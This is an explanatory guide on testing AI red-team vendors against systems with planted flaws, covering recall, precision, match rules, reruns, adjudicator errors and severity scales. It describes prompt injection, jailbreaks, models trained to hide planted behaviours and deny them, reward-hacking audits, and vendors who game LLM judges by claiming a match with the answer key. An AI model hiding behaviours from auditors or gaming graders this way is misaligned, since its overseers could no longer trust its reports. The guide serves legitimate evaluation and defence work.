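# How to score AI red-team vendors on tests with planted flaws

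## What a test with planted flaws measures

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its flaws before a malicious attacker does. The AI field took the term from cybersecurity. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, a post from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a cybersecurity "red team" as one that imitates an attacker against a particular computer system or network. In an AI system, for example, a chatbot may give up confidential data when a user claims to be an administrator. An assistant that reads email may obey an instruction that a stranger hid in a message (prompt injection). A model may drop its safety rules in response to a cleverly worded request (a jailbreak).

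Many organisations pay an outside vendor to red-team their AI systems. A test with planted flaws checks how well the vendor does this work, so it tests the vendor rather than the AI system. The organiser plants known flaws in one or more AI systems, hands the systems to the vendor, and compares the vendor's report with the list of planted flaws.

### What vendors sell and what a buyer can check

Red-teaming services vary widely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that manual attacks remain critical for finding new kinds of vulnerability, while partly or fully automated tools are becoming more common. One commercial service in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* breaks a system into its components, examines them for weaknesses and imitates advanced attackers, then gives the customer a description of the likely routes of attack and advice on closing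 them. For the most advanced models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a handful of government bodies. Whatever the method, the buyer receives a report made up of findings, each of which is a claim that the system has one particular flaw.

When a red-team report lists only two minor problems, the buyer can't tell from it whether the system has few flaws or the vendor missed some. CSET, in a survey of red-teaming tools, compares the exercise to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If they get in, the vault is weak; if it stays locked, "that is evidence that the existing security measures are effective". But a locked vault is good evidence only if the burglars were competent, which is hard for the bank to judge because it could not do the job itself. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues,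 2026) raises the same difficulty about automated services that attack AI agents (systems that use tools and take actions). When such a service finds no violation, the agent may have resisted the attack, or the service may have missed a weakness. The buyer learns of a missed flaw only when somebody else finds it.

A long report is no easier to judge than a short one. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, and more than half of the tools that could run tests directly used an AI model to decide whether a response was harmful. Their documentation did not cover how reliable those decisions were. A vendor that passes such output to the customer unchecked may report many flaws that do not exist.

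OWASP, the non-profit software-security foundation, published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* on 4 February 2026 to help buyers tell serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP wants vendors to produce results that others can reproduce over several turns of conversation, have a human verify any severe finding, and explain how they calculate severity. Its warning signs include stock jailbreak prompts passed off as original work and promises of complete coverage. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* adds that testers should set their minimum coverage in advance and report every category of threat they left untested.

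All of this is worth asking for, especially reproducibility, which will matter when someone has to rule on a disputed finding. But the criteria Help Net Security lists apply to what a vendor reported and how it did the work. None of them involves testing the vendor on a system whose flaws the buyer already knows, so a vendor could document its findings very well and still miss other flaws.

Accreditation is similarly limited. In August 2026 CREST, a non-profit body that accredits cybersecurity firms, opened a scheme for firms that test AI systems. Its assessors look at technical expertise, practitioners' competence, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The first four firms had passed by November (Salivio, 2026, *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*). Accreditation shows a buyer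 that a firm has met a standard, but choosing between two accredited firms requires some measure of how much each one finds.

Public scored comparisons exist, at least for automated tools. Zhou and colleagues ran four services (PyRIT, Dreadnode, Promptfoo and DeepTeam) against ten open-source agent applications. They wrote 46 scenarios, each with a security policy, a specific violation for the service to cause, and a program that checks the application's records for that violation. Each service attempted every scenario three times. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%).

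Those percentages rank the services but don't show how much each one missed. Together, the four services broke 18 of the 46 scenarios at least once, and PyRIT broke 15 of those. PyRIT therefore found 83% of the possible violations if the other 28 scenarios were secure, but only 33% if all 46 were breakable. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody planted the weaknesses, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a failed attack does not show the agent to be secure. Their ranking also uses only the checking program's verdicts, so false claims of success don't lower a service's rank.

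### Seeds, findings and the two basic ratios

Planting flaws gives the organiser known answers to score vendors against. A seed is a flaw that the organiser plants in a test system and records in advance. A target is one AI model or application that the vendors receive, and it may contain several seeds. The organiser's answer key lists every seed and the evidence that would show a vendor has found it. For example, a customer-service assistant might have a seed that makes it disclose another customer's address if the user claims to work in the fraud department, and the evidence would be a transcript containing the fictitious address. Some targets, called clean targets, should contain no seeds, so that the organiser can measure how often a vendor reports flaws where none were planted.

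When the reports come in, an adjudicator, who may be a person or a program, rules on each finding.

| Ruling | What it means | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The finding identifies a particular seed | The seed counts as found |
| Unplanted flaw | The flaw is genuine, but the organiser did not put it there | Counts as a real flaw, though not as a seed |
| Duplicate | The vendor has already reported the same flaw | Drops out before any counting |
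| False alarm | The flaw is not real, or nobody can reproduce it under the agreed rule | Counts against the vendor |

A planted flaw counts as found if at least one finding in the vendor's report matches it, and as missed if none does. If a tester noticed the flaw but left it out of the report, it still counts as missed.

Two ratios follow from these rulings. Recall is the share of seeds that the vendor found:

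$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{seeds found}}{\text{seeds planted}}$$

Precision is the share of the vendor's distinct findings that are real flaws, planted or not:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{seeds found} + \text{unplanted flaws}}{\text{seeds found} + \text{unplanted flaws} + \text{false alarms}}$$

(The formula assumes one distinct finding for each seed found.) The organiser fixes the denominator of recall before the test starts, and it is the same for every vendor. The denominator of precision depends on how much the vendor reports. Either measure is easy to game if used alone. A vendor that files one correct finding in a test with 40 seeds has 100% precision but 2.5% recall, and a vendor that reports every oddity it meets can raise its recall while sharply lowering its precision.

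Recall excludes unplanted flaws because nobody knows how many there are, although recall on the planted flaws can be used to estimate the number. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats a red-teaming exercise as a classification problem, with each response either benign or a jailbreak, which yields accuracy and specificity along with precision and recall. Accuracy and specificity require a count of true negatives, the harmless items that the tester correctly left alone. An open-ended search for flaws has no such count, because there is no list of all the flaws a system might have had but doesn't. Clean targets partly make up for this, since the organiser can count false alarms per clean target.

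### Where the method comes from

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed inserting known errors into a program before testing it, a technique called error seeding. Engineers could use the share of these errors that testers caught to judge how thorough the testing was and to estimate how many of the program's own errors remained.

Proficiency testing evaluates laboratories in a similar way. An organiser sends portions of the same material, such as blood or contaminated flour, to many laboratories, which analyse it and send back their results. The organiser knows the right answer or establishes it independently. For a numerical result, the usual score is z = (x − X)/σ, where x is the laboratory's value, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the scheme tolerates. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. For yes-or-no results, the organiser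 sends some samples that contain a particular microbe and some that do not, then counts misses and false positives separately. The samples without the microbe serve the same purpose as clean targets in a red-team test. A well-known weakness of proficiency testing is that laboratories can often recognise a test sample and may take more care over it than over a patient's. Red-team vendors who know they are being graded have the same temptation.

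The largest recent use of planted flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, in which automated systems found and repaired bugs in real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition in detail. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final, where their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. The scored part of the final had 63 target vulnerabilities. The organisers made most of them by hand, modelling them on old bugs, so that the AI models could not recall the answers from their training data. Eight challenges had no planted bug and tested only whether the systems could find unknown real ones. The organisers also sent out 13 bug alerts, five of them invalid, to test whether the systems could tell valid alerts from invalid ones. DARPA (2025) announced beforehand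 that real flaws nobody had planted could also earn points, under a formula that lowered teams' scores for inaccuracy. In the earlier semifinal, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and one real bug, in the widely used database engine SQLite3.

The AIxCC targets were ordinary programs in C and Java, where a flaw sits in particular lines of code. An AI model's behaviour comes from its training, so flaws have to be planted differently. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them further not to disclose it when asked. To check that the training had worked, they used an automated procedure to test the models in scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour. Every model showed it more strongly than the original model had before training.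 Any organiser needs a check of this kind, because if a flaw was never successfully planted, every vendor will be marked as having missed it.

Sheshadri and colleagues then used the models to score an AI agent equipped with different auditing tools. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the most effective tool. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if at least one was correct. The figures are therefore a form of recall, with no penalty for up to nine wrong guesses. That suits a comparison of research tools, but a buyer who must investigate all ten claims would want a score that also counts the wrong ones.

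### Three vendors

Take an invented test in which a buyer wants to choose between three vendors, A, B and C. The buyer prepares 12 targets. Eight of them contain five seeds each, 40 in all, and the other four are clean. Before the test the buyer grades each seed by the harm it could do: 8 are critical, 12 high and 20 moderate. All three vendors receive all 12 targets, without the answer key. The adjudicator's rulings give these numbers of seeds found:

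| Severity | Planted | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| High | 12 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 18 | 10 | 17 |
| All seeds | 40 | 30 | 26 | 36 |

With duplicates removed, the vendors' findings divide as follows:

| Findings | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with a seed | 30 | 26 | 36 |
| Genuine unplanted flaws | 4 | 2 | 4 |
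| False alarms on targets with seeds | 5 | 16 | 110 |
| False alarms on clean targets | 1 | 8 | 50 |
| All false alarms | 6 | 24 | 160 |
| All distinct findings | 40 | 52 | 200 |

Vendor A's precision, for instance, is (30 + 4)/40, or 85%. Had the buyer counted only matches as real, it would have come out at 75%, and A would have paid for finding four flaws that the buyer did not know about. The ratios for all three are:

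| Measure | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all seeds | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Recall, critical seeds | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Precision | 85% | 54% | 20% |

C has the highest recall and found all eight critical seeds, but four in five of its findings are false alarms. A has by far the highest precision but missed four of the eight critical seeds. B has the lowest recall but found seven of them. A's recall is higher than B's only because A found eight more moderate seeds; B found three more critical seeds and one more high-severity seed than A.

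Reversals like the one between A and B also occur in real data. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, to their agent, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Yet with Petri the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and it identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. The better set-up depends on which behaviour the auditor most needs to catch.

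Which of the three vendors is best likewise depends on the buyer. A hospital whose assistant can change prescriptions may well prefer B to A, since a single critical flaw could kill someone. A small company with one engineer to check the findings might get through A's 40 but not C's 200, leaving some of the critical flaws that C found unread. To rank the vendors, the buyer has to decide how much worse it is to miss a critical flaw than a moderate one, and how many false alarms it would accept to find one real flaw.

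## Deciding whether a finding matches a planted flaw

Every number in the three-vendor tables depends on an adjudicator's rulings, and two adjudicators with different standards can get quite different recall from the same report.

The organiser writes the rule for what counts as a match before any vendor starts, because an organiser who has already read the reports may unintentionally write a rule that favours one vendor. Once the reports are in, the organiser removes the vendors' names, merges duplicates and reruns the evidence for each remaining finding. The adjudicator then decides whether each finding matches a planted flaw, and a second adjudicator checks a sample of those decisions.

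### Writing the match rule

Take the customer-service assistant that discloses another customer's address if the user claims to work in the fraud department. This seed has a trigger (the claim) and a behaviour (the disclosure). A strict rule credits a finding only if it names both. A loose rule credits the right behaviour even when the finding gives the wrong trigger. A partial-credit rule might give half a point for each part. Four possible findings would score as follows:

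| Finding | Strict | Loose | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant discloses another customer's address to anyone who claims to work in the fraud department | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The assistant discloses another customer's address when the user says the matter is urgent | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| The assistant skips its identity check for anyone who claims to work in the fraud department | 0 | 0 | ½ |
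| Users can manipulate the assistant into mishandling data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finding about urgency is hard to judge because the user in the vendor's transcript may have said both that the matter was urgent and that he worked in the fraud department. Replaying the transcript would then reproduce the leak even though the vendor's explanation is wrong, and a buyer who acted on that explanation would fix the assistant's response to urgency and leave the leak open. The organiser can catch this by rerunning the attack with only the trigger the vendor named. If the assistant no longer leaks, the flaw as described does not exist, and under the strict rule the finding is a false alarm.

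Near misses are common. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 265 real code changes, each containing a known security flaw. A model earned credit only if it explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition fails. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. Matching by file location alone would have counted all of those as finds.

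Tests on AI models with planted behaviours have also tended to be strict. Sheshadri and colleagues told their auditing agent to name the specific behaviour and what activates it, or to say that the behaviour is always on. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in a language model and gave no credit for the answer that the model seems to like animals.

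Strict matching is difficult mainly because a trained behaviour rarely has a sharp boundary. A model trained to obey the fraud department may also obey "the security team", and a vendor that reports that trigger has found the same planted flaw. The organiser should therefore try similar triggers before the test and add every one that works to the answer key. A strict rule can also be flexible about how a finding is written up. Yang and colleagues accepted any wording and any cited location, and did not require a working exploit, as long as the explanation of the mechanism was sound.

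The choice of rule can change a ranking. The counts for the three vendors use the strict rule. B filed 16 false alarms on targets with seeds. Suppose four of them named the right behaviour but the wrong trigger, each for a different seed that B otherwise missed. B's recall would be 65% under the strict rule, 70% with half credit and 75% under the loose rule, which is level with A. An adjudicator who records trigger and behaviour as two yes-or-no answers can compute all three figures without rereading anything. The strict figure is the best for grading because a buyer needs the trigger to fix the flaw, but the other two show whether the ranking depends on the rule.

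The rule should also cover findings about the test itself. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives no points for a crash that comes from the harness (the code that feeds inputs to the program), but does not count it against the team's accuracy. The equivalent here would be a vendor reporting that all the fictitious customers share one postcode.

### Removing names and merging duplicates

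An adjudicator who expects a famous firm to do well may read its vague findings generously. A vendor's layout and phrasing can give it away even after its name is removed, so the organiser should copy every finding into one template with the claimed trigger, the claimed behaviour and the steps to reproduce it. The buyer in the three-vendor test would shuffle all 292 findings together under codes that only the organiser can trace. Any check on the adjudicator should also be blind. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports that its own audit of its automated judges was not blind and recommends that human raters label the same calls without knowing which model produced them.

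A vendor may file duplicate findings. Suppose it files five on the customer-service assistant, showing that a user who claims to work in the fraud department can obtain another customer's address, phone number, email, order history and date of birth. These are five flaws if grouped by symptom but one if grouped by root cause, because the assistant accepts the same unverified claim each time and a single repair would stop all five.

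In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents hunt for bugs in core components of Windows and counted two reports as duplicates only if one minimal fix would block both. They checked this method on 48 reports of ten known bugs. A language model that compared the explanations recognised all ten bugs correctly, while grouping the reports by the program's state when it crashed, a common way to sort crashes, produced 20 groups.

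The organiser can often test whether all five attacks share a root cause by removing the planted flaw and rerunning them. If all five stop working, they exploited the same flaw. DARPA similarly used the organisers' own repairs, together with the crashes, to decide which submissions exercised the same vulnerability. In its guide's worked example, ten attack inputs from four teams and the organisers reduce to four vulnerabilities.

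Sorting by symptom can also merge separate flaws. One planted flaw might make the system leak addresses to a fake fraud investigator, and another might make it leak them when an email contains a hidden instruction. The leaked address looks the same in both transcripts, and an adjudicator who merged them would credit the vendor with one find instead of two. Kim and colleagues did not include such look-alikes in their check on known bugs, but in one of their experiments human reviewers reversed seven of the 70 merges the language model had made.

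DARPA gave no points for a duplicate but did not count it against accuracy. This rule is sensible for vendors too, because extra routes to the same flaw help the buyer test a repair, and penalizing duplicates would encourage vendors to leave them out.

One finding may cover several seeds. For example, five seeds might each make an assistant obey people who claim a different role: doctor, police officer, auditor, administrator or fraud investigator. A vendor reports that the assistant "obeys anyone who claims authority". Under the strict rule, the vendor earns credit for each role it names and demonstrates, so a report with transcripts for two roles earns two seeds. The organiser then splits the finding into two entries so that the precision formula still works. However, if one repair removes all five weaknesses, the organiser has counted one flaw five times. It is much better to discover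 this before the test.

### Rerunning the evidence

An ordinary program given the same input usually does the same thing. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attack that worked for the vendor may fail for the organiser. The match rule therefore needs a threshold: at least *k* successes in *n* reruns. If an attack truly works with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is

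$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

For three possible thresholds this gives:

| How often the attack really works | At least 1 in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 3 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of runs | 18% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10% of runs | 65% | 7% | 59% |
| 20% of runs | 89% | 32% | 96% |
| 50% of runs | 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If an attack must succeed in at least 3 of 10 reruns, one that works half the time nearly always passes, while one that works a fifth of the time usually fails. That is harsh, because a real attacker can try again and would probably succeed within a few attempts. Requiring only 1 success in 10 passes most attacks that work a fifth of the time, but it also passes nearly a fifth of those that work only once in fifty runs. Requiring 3 successes in 30 reruns separates these two kinds of attack much better. The extra reruns take little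 time for a single prompt, but for an attack that takes an agent an hour, the organiser may have to accept ten reruns.

Kim and colleagues reran each reported crash four times and accepted it if it occurred at least once. Of their 248 distinct bugs, 62 failed to reproduce in at least one of the four reruns. Requiring one attack to succeed all four times would have left 189 bugs, but would not have changed the ranking of the AI models by the estimated value of their bugs. One success is a reasonable standard for a crash in the core of an operating system, which should rarely happen by chance. It is less suitable for language models, which often misbehave without anyone having planted a flaw.

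For that reason the organiser must also run the attack on an unseeded version of the system. If the address leaks in six of ten runs with the seed and in none without it, the seed is very probably responsible. If it leaks in four runs with the seed and three without, the vendor has found a general weakness, which counts as an unplanted flaw rather than a match. Ten runs of each version can easily be too few to tell. If both versions were equally prone to leak and three leaks occurred in the 20 runs, all three would occur in the seeded version about 10% of the time. An attack that only just passes "3 in 10" therefore needs more runs before the organiser attributes the leaks to the seed.

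Yang and colleagues included such a control by pairing each flawed code change with a repaired one. The AI models often wrote almost identical findings for both, so an adjudicator who only compared the text with the answer key would have credited a flaw that was no longer there. Organisers can reduce this problem by planting behaviours that the original system rarely shows. Talaei and colleagues chose a preference for the soft drink Fanta as one of their planted biases partly because the original model did not already favour it.

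Reruns must also use the vendor's exact set-up, including the system prompt, the tools and the earlier conversation. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to audit another for reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks). In one pairing, the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when they gave the auditing model transcripts from a related benchmark, even though the audited model stayed the same. If a vendor's attack adapts to each reply, replaying its old messages may fail even when the finding is valid, so the vendor should hand over the program or instructions that generated them.

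### Ruling on the match

The adjudicator now has an anonymous finding, the answer key and the results of the reruns. A simple program can settle some questions, such as whether the fictitious address appears in the transcript. A person usually has to judge whether the vendor's explanation matches the seed. Most of the practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) still trusted human judgement more than automated judgement, though they lacked shared standards for choosing human judges.

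A second adjudicator should rule on a sample of the findings without seeing the first one's answers. Raw agreement between the two can be misleadingly high. In the three-vendor test, 200 of the 292 findings match no seed, so someone who rejected every finding without reading it would agree with a perfect adjudicator 68% of the time. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

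Language models now do much of this work, and they do it well when comparing a report with a known answer. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested three OpenAI models as judges of reports on flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). All three accepted all 120 slightly reworded correct findings. GPT-5 wrongly accepted three of 120 incorrect ones, and the two newer models accepted one each. When the incorrect reports opened with a statement that they matched the answer key, GPT-5 accepted four and the newer models still accepted one each. Vendors have a motive to add such statements, so the organiser should remove them when copying findings into the template.

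Kim and colleagues paired 30 real crashes with false explanations, and their language-model adjudicator rejected the false explanation in all 270 attempts. A version with tools to inspect the software did slightly worse, accepting a false explanation five times. Each time, it had found a different, real bug and credited the report with it. An adjudicator should rule on what the vendor wrote, but one that can investigate may give the vendor credit for what the adjudicator itself found.

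These tests probably overstate the models' accuracy, since researchers (or another model) wrote the wrong answers, and a real vendor's near misses may be subtler. Evidence from real reports is more limited. In Yang and colleagues' test, two Anthropic models agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Yang and colleagues examined 25 of the disagreements and sided with the main adjudicator, Claude Opus 5.5, in 21. But models from one company may make the same mistakes, which their agreement would not reveal.

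Results are worse when there is no answer key. Slater and colleagues had three models score how badly another model had behaved, and agreement was only moderate (alpha between 0.63 and 0.75). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety judges, including LlamaGuard-3, with human labels on responses to jailbreak attacks. The full set of labels covered 6,642 responses, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample lacked easy refusals, because people had labelled only responses that another automated judge had marked as harmful, and the judges were older and smaller than the models in the other tests. Even so, these judges had agreed closely with people in earlier validation. Organisers cannot assume that an adjudicator that did well elsewhere will do well on their own vendors' findings, particularly on possible unplanted flaws, which have no answer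 key.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a sensible way to divide the work. A language model from a different family than the systems under test makes the first ruling, since models tend to favour output from their own family. People then recheck every match and a sample of the rest. The three vendors have 92 matches and 200 other findings. If the second adjudicator rechecks 50 of those 200 at random and finds no mistakes, about ten wrongly rejected findings could plausibly remain, so it makes sense to read every rejected finding on a target where the vendor missed a critical seed.

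### Correcting recall for the adjudicator's errors

When a test has too many matches for people to recheck, the organiser can estimate the adjudicator's error rates from a labelled sample and correct the total. This correction is still needed with better instructions because, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), language-model judges remain inaccurate even after developers optimise their prompts or train them on human labels.

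Two error rates matter. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of truly found seeds that the adjudicator marks as found. Specificity, *c*, is the share of truly missed seeds that it marks as missed. If *r* is true recall, the adjudicator will on average report

$$r_{\text{observed}} = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)$$

The first term covers correct credits and the second covers wrongful ones. Solving for *r* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

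$$r = \frac{r_{\text{observed}} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose a language model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity had made the rulings for the three vendors. Correcting for its errors changes A's recall from 75% to (0.75 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 76.5%. B's changes from 65% to 64.7%, and C's from 90% to 94.1%. With these error rates, observed recall is too low when true recall is above two-thirds and too high when it is below, so vendors look more alike than they are.

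Lee and colleagues give a formula for the corrected figure's confidence interval, which allows for error in both the test and the labelled sample. With 100 found and 100 missed seeds in the labelled sample, A's 95% interval runs from about 58% to 91%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 40 seeds in the test, so labelling more examples would barely narrow it. The correction also adjusts only the total and can't identify which seeds the adjudicator got wrong, so a buyer who cares most about the eight critical seeds needs people to check each of those rulings.

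### Wrongful credit from long lists of guesses

An adjudicator's specificity depends partly on how many findings the vendor files. Suppose a vendor files ten wrong findings on a target, and each has a 2% chance of being wrongly matched to a seed the vendor missed. The chance that at least one is matched is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Sheshadri and colleagues also allowed their agent ten guesses without penalty.

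C filed 110 false alarms on eight seeded targets, or about 14 per target, while A filed fewer than one per target. If each false alarm has the same 2% chance of being wrongly matched to a missed seed, C would receive undeserved credit for about a quarter of the seeds it missed, and A for about 1%. The adjudicator's effective specificity is therefore 76% for C and 99% for A, so the organiser has to estimate it separately for each vendor. Using these values instead of 90% changes A's corrected recall from 76.5% to 79% and C's from 94% to 93%. The effect on C is small only because C missed so few seeds. A vendor that found nothing and filed 14 wrong findings on every target would score about 25% on average.

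Repeated attempts cause the same problem. Talaei and colleagues ran 30 separate audits of each model, and about a quarter of the audits reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. The idea may have come from a prompt that Sheshadri and colleagues published with their agent, which uses pro-nuclear arguments as its example of a well-specified answer. If an organiser accepted any flaw reported in at least one of ten such audits, they would accept this nonexistent bias about 94% of the time. Talaei and colleagues instead reported the share of audits that identified the planted preference.

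The best protection against lucky guesses is to require evidence for every match. A lucky guess may resemble an entry in the answer key, but it is unlikely to come with an attack that passes the rerun and works better on the seeded system than on the unseeded one. Where a rerun is impractical, the organiser can ask vendors to rank their findings for each target and score only a fixed number from the top of each list.

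## Weighting flaws by severity

Ordinary recall charges a vendor as much for missing a moderate flaw as for missing a critical one. A buyer who minds the critical misses more can give each seed a severity weight, a number of points that reflects the harm the flaw could do, and compute weighted recall:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{points of seeds found}}{\text{points of all seeds}}$$

If a critical flaw is worth 3 points, a high one 2 and a moderate one 1, the 40 seeds are worth 8 × 3 + 12 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 68 points. Vendor A found 4 critical, 8 high and 18 moderate seeds, which earn 12 + 16 + 18 = 46 points, or 68%. Vendor B found 7 critical, 9 high and 10 moderate seeds, which earn 21 + 18 + 10 = 49 points, or 72%. Weighting by severity puts B ahead, although its ordinary recall was ten percentage points lower than A's.

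| Weights (critical, high, moderate) | Points available | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 68 | 68% | 72% | 93% |
| 10, 5, 1 | 160 | 61% | 78% | 95% |

C leads in every row. It found more seeds than B at every severity, so B cannot outscore it under any weights, and it found only one fewer moderate seed than A. C's weakness is its false alarms, which severity weights do not affect.

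Between A and B, the weights decide. Let a moderate flaw be worth 1, a high one *h* and a critical one *c*. A found three fewer critical seeds than B, one fewer high and eight more moderate, so A's lead in points is

$$(4-7)c + (8-9)h + (18-10) = 8 - 3c - h$$

A leads only when 3*c* + *h* is under 8. We can assume a high flaw is worth at least as much as a moderate one and no more than a critical one. In that case, A leads if a critical flaw is worth less than 2 moderate ones, and B leads if it is worth more than 2⅓. A buyer choosing between these two vendors therefore only has to decide whether missing one critical flaw is clearly worse than missing two moderate ones, and doesn't need exact weights.

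Equal weighting is also a choice about how much each severity counts. The organiser planted 20 moderate flaws and 8 critical ones, so under equal weights moderate flaws supply half of the score and critical flaws a fifth. Under weights of 10, 5 and 1, from critical down to moderate, moderate flaws supply an eighth of the score and critical flaws supply half. An organiser that plants more moderate flaws because they are easy to make also raises their share of the score.

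### Where the weights can come from

The best-known severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained for ordinary software by FIRST, an association of security-incident teams. An analyst answers questions about how an attacker would reach the flaw and what damage would follow, and a formula converts the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 4.0 to 6.9 medium. The current version, 4.0, rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to connected systems.

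CVSS suits data leaks because loss of confidentiality is one of the things it measures. It is a poor fit for jailbreaks because if a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the damage falls on people and not on the chatbot's data or software. CVSS has the same problem with a hidden behaviour such as flattery. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier critics who found no empirical or theoretical justification for the version 3 formula and objected that it ignored danger to human life, for example from a flaw in a medical device.

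OWASP has adapted CVSS for AI agents in a draft system called AIVSS. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for features that could make the same flaw more damaging, such as acting without human approval, using powerful tools or keeping memories between sessions:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[\text{CVSS} + (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

*F* is the sum of ten such features, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* depends on whether attackers are known to use the flaw and is normally 0.97. *M* is 1 unless the system has working defences, which can lower it to 0.67. For example, a data leak with a CVSS score of 6.0 scores 6.8 (medium) in a simple chatbot with *F* = 2 and 8.7 (high) in an agent with *F* = 7.

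That makes AIVSS a better fit for agent misuse. However, the formula narrows the gaps between the scores of different flaws in the same powerful agent. With *F* = 7, a flaw that scores 4.0 on CVSS rises to 8.1 and one that scores 9.0 rises to 9.7. A buyer who used those numbers as weights would treat the two flaws as nearly equal.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agent misuse on a seven-level scale, based on what the agent did. A blocked attempt is level 1, a reversible action that affects only the user is level 2, and an irreversible one is level 3. Level 4 means the effect reached someone else, level 5 that the agent gave away access or other privileges, and level 6 that it took a series of increasingly harmful actions. These levels are fairly easy to apply because they depend on recorded actions, but they don't account for how much was at stake. For example,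 giving a stranger access to a file with no sensitive information ranks higher (level 5) than emailing them a customer database (level 4).

AI developers and testing firms have begun to publish their own severity scales for jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a common industry framework on 30 June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), and then published a draft for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The draft adds up scores on four axes: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4.

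Because the first axis compares the jailbreak with existing tools, severity changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak is level 0. An organiser who reuses seeds from an old test should grade them again. The fourth axis is also awkward for scoring vendors, because techniques that are easy to discover get a higher severity, so a vendor would earn extra points for finding them.

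Graders at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for developers, first judge how harmful a request was without seeing the answer, then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wants to check their own code, but a critical one if the user has named a target. The answer key therefore has to state which requests trigger a planted jailbreak, because graders can't rate its severity without them.

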